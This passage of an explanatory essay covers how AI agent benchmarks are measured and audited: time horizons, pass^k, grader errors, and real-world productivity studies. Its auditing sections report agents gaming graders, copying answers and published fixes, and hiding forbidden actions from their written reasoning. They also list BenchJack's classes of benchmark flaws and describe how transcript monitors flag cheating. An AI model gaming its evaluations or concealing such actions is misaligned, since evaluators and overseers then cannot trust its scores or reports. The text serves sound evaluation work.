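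The 2025 study estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models. Most of the new estimates were within the earlier confidence intervals.

These hours measure how long people take to complete a task, not how long an agent takes, which is usually much less. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

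The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says an experienced employee would probably be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what someone who knows the job does in a day.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, though many buyers would find one more useful. On the example curve, that horizon would be under two and a half minutes. Measuring it would take many very short tasks, and even one broken task in a hundred would make the result unreliable.

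### When the tasks are too short

An evaluator can find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time only if the agent fails a fair number of the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged set take people 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

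A simplified example shows how sensitive such estimates become to a single task. Suppose the curve has *b* = 1 and its position depends only on five tasks of 16 hours each. An agent that solves three of them gets a horizon of 24 hours, while one that solves four gets 64 hours, nearly three times as long.

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cheating made it worse. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested in its basic harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

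| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures shows how often the model solves tasks by permitted means, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

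METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. The "11 hours" and "270 hours" figures mostly reflect the choice of scoring rule, so they mean little when quoted without it.

METR has since moved towards other kinds of task. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

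On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new chart includes far longer tasks than the old one and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

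Longer tasks let a benchmark measure more capable agents. But paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive, so the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates.

### How much the human times matter

METR treats each task's average human time as exact, even when only a few people attempted the task or nobody completed it. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data with the uncertainty in these times included, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

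A systematic error in the human times would matter more. If they were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check, but even so, the growth rate is safer to quote than the horizons themselves.

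*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a different objection, that a fixed 50% threshold ignores how often people fail. This is fair, because people don't finish every eight-hour task either. The paper instead measures the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the faster rate is hard to trust, because if the two curves fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small improvement in one moves the crossing a long way. Once the agent's curve is above the human one everywhere, there is no crossing to measure.

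A time horizon also applies only to the set of tasks it was measured on. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. That would put their 50% horizon somewhere near two hours, far below METR's figures for leading models. Success rates also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, because automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks.

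He has a point, but the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a job that takes one of them two hours could take METR's outsiders much longer. That would account for some of the gap, though nobody has timed both groups on the same tasks to find out how much.

### Full completion and partial credit

METR's curve treats each attempt as a success or a failure. On long tasks this discards a lot of information, since an agent that completes 30 of 31 parts scores zero, just like one that completes none. Many benchmarks therefore give partial credit, usually for the share of checks or stages the agent got right.

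Suppose two agents each fill in ten sales quotes, and each quote has ten fields. Agent A gets nine fields right in every quote, so it scores 90% on partial credit and 0% on full completion. Agent B gets six quotes entirely right and every field wrong in the other four, so it scores 60% on both. B is far more useful if any mistake ruins a quote, but A may be the better assistant if a salesperson can spot and correct one bad field in a minute.

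The share of quotes completed in full can also change faster than per-field accuracy. If a quote has ten independent fields, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time completes 35% of quotes in full. At 95% per field, it completes 60%. Because a 5-point gain in per-field accuracy here raises full completion by 25 points, a sudden jump in full completion can come from steady progress on individual fields.

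One model's full-completion rate can't be compared with another's partial-credit score. Results for OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld, include 20.6% full completion for one model and 72.6% partial credit for another. These figures don't establish which model is better. If a finished task earns full credit, the first model's partial-credit score could be anywhere from 20.6% to nearly 100%, and the second model could have finished anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

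Partial credit is most useful on tasks that almost no agent finishes. For example, evaluators can score an agent on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack by how many steps it completes. This distinguishes an agent that gets stuck at the third step from one that reaches the thirtieth, although both fail to take over the network.

The average number of completed steps can still hide how often an agent finishes the task. A mean of 16 steps could come from an agent that always gets stuck halfway, or from one that completes all 32 steps in half of its runs and none in the others. Only the second agent ever carries out the attack, so a risk assessment also needs the share of complete runs. Counting steps also gives easy and very hard steps equal weight. If most of the easy steps come first, an agent can get half the marks without showing much of the skill the task was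 meant to test.

The designer should therefore decide before the runs how much an unfinished job is worth to the person who ordered it. A report with nine good chapters out of ten may be nearly as valuable as the whole report, but a half-finished database transfer can be worse than no transfer.

### Three successes in a row

A single pass doesn't show that an agent will succeed again on the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench to measure this, since a customer-service agent meets much the same request over and over. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks:

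pass^k = average of *pᵢᵏ* over all tasks

where *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of success on task *i*.

An agent's average pass rate alone doesn't determine its pass^3, the chance that it succeeds at a task three times in a row. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs. If every task is equally hard for it, pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%. If it always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, pass^3 is 60%. Any other mix of task difficulties gives a figure between those two.

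Real agents are also in between. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each mixed task, its average pass rate would be 50% and its pass^3 would be 37.5%. With the same average pass rate but equally difficult tasks, pass^3 would be only 12.5%. ShellBench's results are similar. 44.4% of single runs passed, and all three runs passed in 28.2% of cases, compared with the roughly 9% expected if the tasks were equally difficult.

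"Every time" here means in all six runs, which is too few to prove that an agent is dependable. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task on each run will pass all six more than half the time. A company that needs a failure rate below 1% would need about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the agent meets it.

With *n* attempts at a task and *c* successes, the standard estimate of pass^k is

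C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 16.7%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 21.6%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average when the rate comes from a few runs. Calculating pass@k directly from the observed rate underestimates it on average, as the previous section showed.

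Pass^k measures repeated success on one task, so it is easy to misapply to a series of different tasks. If the sales manager sends the agent three different requests, drawn at random from the usual mix, the chance that all three succeed is 21.6% (0.6³), however the agent's failures are distributed across tasks. A high pass^3 helps her when she sends the same standard order every Monday, rather than different requests, because an order that worked last week will probably work again.

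### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Repeating the same run is only one test of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also covers robustness and predictability. An agent is robust if it still succeeds when, for example, someone rewords the request or a tool breaks down, and predictable if people can tell when it is likely to fail. The paper's main finding is that recent gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability.

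METR's charts seem to show the opposite. The 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon. Both findings can be true because the 80% horizon measures average success across tasks of a given length. An agent could reach 80% by solving four in five of those tasks every time or by having an 80% chance on each. The horizon can therefore rise while the agent remains just as erratic on any particular task. METR's measure also doesn't test how agents handle reworded requests or broken tools.

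Measures of consistency can mislead when accuracy changes too. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. If a better model raises an agent's pass rate from 5% to 50% by giving it an even chance on each task, its results will vary much more from run to run, even though the agent has improved. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated success, but it tends to rise with accuracy even if the agent is no steadier. To see whether an agent has become steadier, an evaluator can compare its pass^3 with the lowest and highest values possible at its pass rate. At a 60% pass rate, the lowest is 21.6%, when every task has the same chance of success, and the highest is 60%, when the agent always passes the same tasks and always fails the rest.

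Steadiness helps the medical equipment maker mainly if someone can work out which requests the agent fails. Suppose the quoting agent handles 60% of requests correctly, and nearly all its failures are on orders with custom parts. The company can send those orders to a person and let the agent handle the rest with occasional checks. If the same number of failures were spread randomly across requests, somebody would have to check every quote.

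## Auditing the runs before reporting a score

Every measure so far, from a simple pass rate to pass^k, assumes that a stored failure means the agent failed and a stored pass means it did the task. But the grader may never have run, the machine may have crashed halfway, or the agent may have found a way to pass without doing the work. The score alone doesn't reveal these problems, because 30% is a believable result whether the agents failed or the software skipped half of the grading.

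### A grader that ran half the time

The best-documented case comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and other critics of careless agent evaluation built. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both a harness written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, scores were 13 points lower with the general-purpose harness. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu re-examined HAL's published records and traced the gap to the grading rather than to a weakness of general agents on specialised work.

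τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. Either the agent calls a tool that closes it, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer answers a message with a stop marker. The general harness instead works until it considers the job done, sends the customer one last message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply to that message with the stop marker, so the grader never compares the databases. HAL stored these runs as failures.

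The grader had scored 98% of the runs in the benchmark's own harness but only 51% of those in the general harness. To grade the rest, Liu replayed each agent's tool calls in a copy of the airline's system and applied τ-bench's grading rule, without running any model again. Accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 in the general harness and barely changed in the other, which closed the 13-point gap between them.

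Most of that gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look things up, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change, so HAL had certainly recorded some solved tasks as failures. Despite the tie, seven of the nine models still did worse in the general harness, most by a few points and o3 by 11. These gaps are uncertain because some models had as few as 40 runs.

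### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

Liu found two more errors in HAL's records. HAL's logging can record a model call twice when one layer of software passes it to another, and HAL added up both entries. Of 134 runs with logs, HAL listed exactly double the true cost for 70 and the correct cost for 46. For example, it listed $149.98 for a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $74.99. Because HAL doubled only some costs, the cheaper of two agents can look more expensive.

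The other error put the grader's actions into the agents' records. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the same simulated system that the agent used, and the system adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet its list of actions contained the entire correct solution. Anyone who uses these records to study agents or train a model is partly using the grader's actions. In the first audit, Liu assumed that the grader's actions always came at the end of a record, and so missed 73 runs where they were in the middle.

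Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three. By then they had added warnings to the leaderboard, and the airline page now describes the general harness's scores as a lower bound. People who copied the old numbers won't see these warnings. The maintainers responded quickly and openly, but by 3 November they had not recalculated the costs or changed the downloadable records.

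### When the grader changes

τ²-bench lets users grade saved runs again with a newer grader, so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tried this on public files and found that the new verdicts could themselves mislead.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on saved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | the maintainers repaired the grader and announced it | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
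| Airline | 14 of 50 tasks got new criteria | 77 of 800 verdicts flipped, and scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | the software failed to recognise one type of run | four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

In the telecom case, the software rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools, so steps the customer had taken no longer worked, but it still printed an ordinary-looking score. The banking repair was correct, and the maintainers published scores from before and after it, but an unchanged model still rose four places.

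A new version of a benchmark can change scores while leaving the ranking almost intact. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The version therefore matters most when comparing a score from the new version with one from the old.

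### Crashes and memory limits

Agents on coding benchmarks install programs and run tests, so their results depend on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. In Anthropic's runs, up to 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors. Its system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short spikes.

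To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resources allowed | Machine error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| three times as much | 2.1% | no clear change |
| no limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but barely raised the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the error rate fell, because agents could now use methods that need more resources, such as installing large software libraries. Ample resources therefore make the test easier as well as more stable.

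The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the setups are known to match. It has confirmed the pattern on several Claude models but hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

Technical problems can also remove tasks from a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, according to Epoch AI. If a model passes 334 of 477 tasks, its score is 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. The interface used to connect to the model can change the score too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that MiniMax found a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and standard ones.

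### What a benchmark would let through

Grader gaming means obtaining a passing grade without doing the task. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how easily popular benchmarks could be gamed by building an agent that tried only to obtain passing grades. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

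The same team then automated the search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies a benchmark's software, lists its weaknesses and builds an attack. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The researchers sorted the 219 flaws it found into eight classes:

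- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can alter what the grader relies on.
- The answers are within the agent's reach, for example in a file beside the task.
- The grader executes material that the agent supplied.
- A language model acting as judge can mistake text in the agent's work for instructions.
- The grader looks for words or phrases that a wrong answer can also contain.
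- The scoring rule rewards something easier than the task.
- The grader trusts a report that the agent can influence.
- The agent has more access than the task requires.

A single flaw in the first class can expose every task, while many other flaws affect only one. Flaws in the first class also often made repairs fail. After one round of repairs, almost none of the original attacks worked, but BenchJack found new ones. Its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which kept the grader well separated from the agent. After three rounds, BenchJack succeeded on fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. Other attackers might still succeed, but separating the grader from the agent at the start works better than patching flaws later.

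### What agents have done in practice

BenchJack got the Berkeley scores by studying the graders' code and looking for ways around them, so the scores show what is possible on these benchmarks, not that the agents on the leaderboards did the same. Estimating how agents actually behave requires records of ordinary runs.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation records for runs that had succeeded through cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) reports the rates it found, all of which are lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they found answers online in 0.3%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target server instead of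 exploiting the intended weakness.

Agents try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models that the UK institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five sometimes broke the rules or left the permitted scope, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the runs by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating remaining in those results.

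More capable models didn't attempt to cheat more often in AISI's tests. However, CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible to solve legitimately. Some leading models then cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The two findings are compatible because a strong model has less need for a shortcut when it can solve the task.

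On some public benchmarks, the effect on scores has been much larger than in CAISI's figures. IQuest-Coder's developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' later commit history. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. After Cursor removed the commit history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

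Counting every run with a retrieved fix as a failure would have cut the score to about 32%, far below the 73.0% the model reached without access to such fixes. As with METR's time horizons, this rule can understate what a model can do, so it is better to block that access and rerun the tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This is their reply to people who say that a shortcut that works is still a success. An engineer may reasonably look up a published fix, but a company's new bug won't have one. Evaluators also have to state their rules clearly. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench instructions hadn't told agents not to search for answers. It now runs its coding evaluations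 offline.

### Language models as readers of logs

If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 30 runs at random has about a 91% chance of finding no cheating. Reading thousands of long records by hand is rarely practical, so evaluators use language models to decide which ones people should read.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI uses three models to review runs. Each model receives the full record, the original verdict, the intended solution, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, then rates its confidence that the run involved cheating from 1 to 10. The reported cheating rates count cases where the three ratings average at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewing models noticeably more reliable. While developing the system, CAISI preferred models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false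 alarm but won't see a case that the models missed.

Even an accurate reader raises many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 10,000 runs with a cheating rate of 0.5%, it flags 45 of the 50 cheating runs and 199 runs without cheating, so only 18% of its flags are correct. If the cheating rate were 10%, 83% of its flags would be correct. People therefore need to confirm the flags before anyone removes a pass or publishes a cheating rate.

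Auditors need to read an agent's actions because asking the agent about them can miss cheating. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often uninformative too. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

A reader that sees one run at a time can also miss patterns across runs, such as the same unexplained answer appearing in hundreds of them. Meerkat, a tool from DebugML, groups similar runs and investigates the suspicious groups. It found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

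Wang and colleagues argue for repairing benchmarks before anyone runs them, citing several studies that found such detectors unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues answer that designers can't foresee every shortcut, and that looking for one behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the original task. Both arguments are sound, so evaluators should repair the benchmark first and still check the records afterwards. They should also measure a detector's errors on human-labelled runs that weren't used to write its instructions, because a detector that works on hacking challenges may do badly on price quotes.

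### An audit of 200 runs

Suppose the medical equipment maker tests its quoting agent on 200 new requests, and the software records 120 passes, or 60%.

The company first counts the grader's verdicts. The grader produced verdicts for only 184 of the 200 runs, so the software stored the other 16 as failures without grading them. A check like this would have exposed HAL's problem immediately. Liu recommends printing the share of runs that were graded beside every score.

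The company learns from the error logs why 16 runs have no verdict. In ten runs, the agent finished the quote but ended the conversation in a way that didn't start the grader. The company grades the saved spreadsheets from those runs, and 7 pass. In the other six, the machine crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the company repeats those runs, and 4 pass. It doesn't repeat ordinary failures, because a second chance would move the score closer to pass@2. It would have counted a crash as a failure if the agent had caused it by exceeding a memory limit set in advance.

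There are now 131 passes. A language model reads them all and flags 12. Staff read those 12 in full, along with 30 of the unflagged passes and 30 failures. Leaderboards sometimes check only passes or only failures. Under Terminal-Bench's plan, for instance, an agent would review every passing run in a submission, which can find false passes but not false fails. Kirgis and colleagues looked for false fails on τ-bench's airline tasks, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

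Staff regrade the 12 flagged passes by hand and find that four are sound. In five, the agent copied a finished quote that an earlier run had left in the shared folder, so the company counts them as failures until it can reproduce them in a clean folder. The other three are disputed because the agent guessed the discount correctly instead of asking the colleague who knew it.

All 30 sampled unflagged passes are sound, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-pass rate of up to about 10%, or roughly 11 of the 119 unflagged passes.

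Two of the 30 failures contain correct quotes that the grader rejected because the total was stored as text. The company repairs the grader, tests it on its collection of known good and bad quotes, and gives it a new version number. It then regrades all 200 saved results, keeping the five copied quotes as failures. Four results change, all from fail to pass.

| Stage | Change | Passes out of 200 |
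|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | | 120 |
| Finished runs graded for the first time | +7 | 127 |
| Crashed runs repeated | +4 | 131 |
| Copied quotes counted as failures | −5 | 126 |
| All results regraded with the repaired grader | +4 | 130 |
| Disputed passes counted as failures | −3 | 127 |

The company reports 65.0% with the disputed passes and 63.5% without them, and names the grader's version. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the 1.5-point difference hardly matters. The audit's 5-point correction matters more. The company has to audit the old agent's runs in the same way, or it may mistake those 5 points for an improvement in the new agent.

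## Comparing benchmark gains with results outside the benchmark

After its audit, the medical equipment maker knows how often its agent produced a quote that passed a fair grader, but not yet whether the sales staff get more done. The last check on a benchmark gain is to look for a matching improvement in work nobody wrote a test for, such as code review, a software team's output or a research paper. This evidence is slow to collect, and it is often hard to interpret because the agent is rarely the only thing that changed.

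### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

In March 2026 METR compared SWE-bench Verified's automated verdicts with those of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

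The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected. In a small check of such patches, covering 27 issues, the maintainers found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests.

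Maintainers can also reject good work, or disagree with each other about it. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

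The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones. The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. The 50% in the example could therefore be from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and their adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If the true human baseline were only 55%, the gap would still be about 18 points.

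Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project, so objections to style don't explain all the rejections. METR also used a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores by this standard were again roughly half the test scores.

### A firm gap and an uncertain trend

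METR also asked whether acceptance was rising as fast as the test scores. The table gives both results, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number in the last column means acceptance rose more slowly.

| Patches included | Test score minus acceptance, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
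| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The middle column is consistent. Test scores were well above acceptance in every row, by at least four standard errors.

The last column is much weaker evidence. For all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. GPT-5 is the only one of the five that did not lead the field when it came out, and its patches had more code quality problems than the Claude models' patches. Without GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance. In scikit-learn, the trend goes the other way.

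The share of patches that maintainers accept can rise by fewer points than the test score even if the benchmark is as informative as before. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests and none that fail. If the test score rises from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%. Acceptance gains half as many points, although a passing patch is as likely to be accepted as before.

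METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Few SWE-bench tasks are long enough to estimate these figures precisely, so the results support a large gap but not an exact ratio.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and sends a revised version. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style and project conventions. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, which made their job harder, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

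All five models are now old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a comment by Joel Becker, one of the researchers, that when capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly. That may be right, but it assumes that performance under human review improves about as fast as performance on tests, and we can't tell from the last column of the table whether it does.

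### How much time developers save

A developer can save time with a patch that needs corrections, or lose time on one that passes review. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on well-known projects they regularly worked on, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, leading models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

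Because the draw was random, differences between the tasks are unlikely to explain the result. But the result applies to experts working on code they knew well, and AI might have helped newcomers more.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

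The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is consistent with the rise in benchmark scores over the same period, but other things changed as well. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

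Surveys avoid that problem but introduce others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For instance, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart wouldn't have been worth making without AI. Epoch AI raises the same problem with comparing actual working time to the time the same code would have taken by hand, since people might never have written that code by hand.

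Even the lower figures may be too high. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

### More pull requests and more commits

Company records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

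That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. This gave a main estimate of 1.46 times. It still isn't a clean causal effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use them more.

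The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that the target didn't lead people to split their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. A change in reviewing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of reversed changes didn't rise, but the records don't show how many defects reached customers or how useful the added code was.

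The company's experience also can't show that higher-scoring models caused the gain. Three leading Claude models came out during the study, and output rose after each release. But He and colleagues found an equally large apparent effect when they tested a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model appeared. Developers were using AI more every month, so output would have appeared to rise after almost any date.

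In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

| Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
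| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, output at each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is

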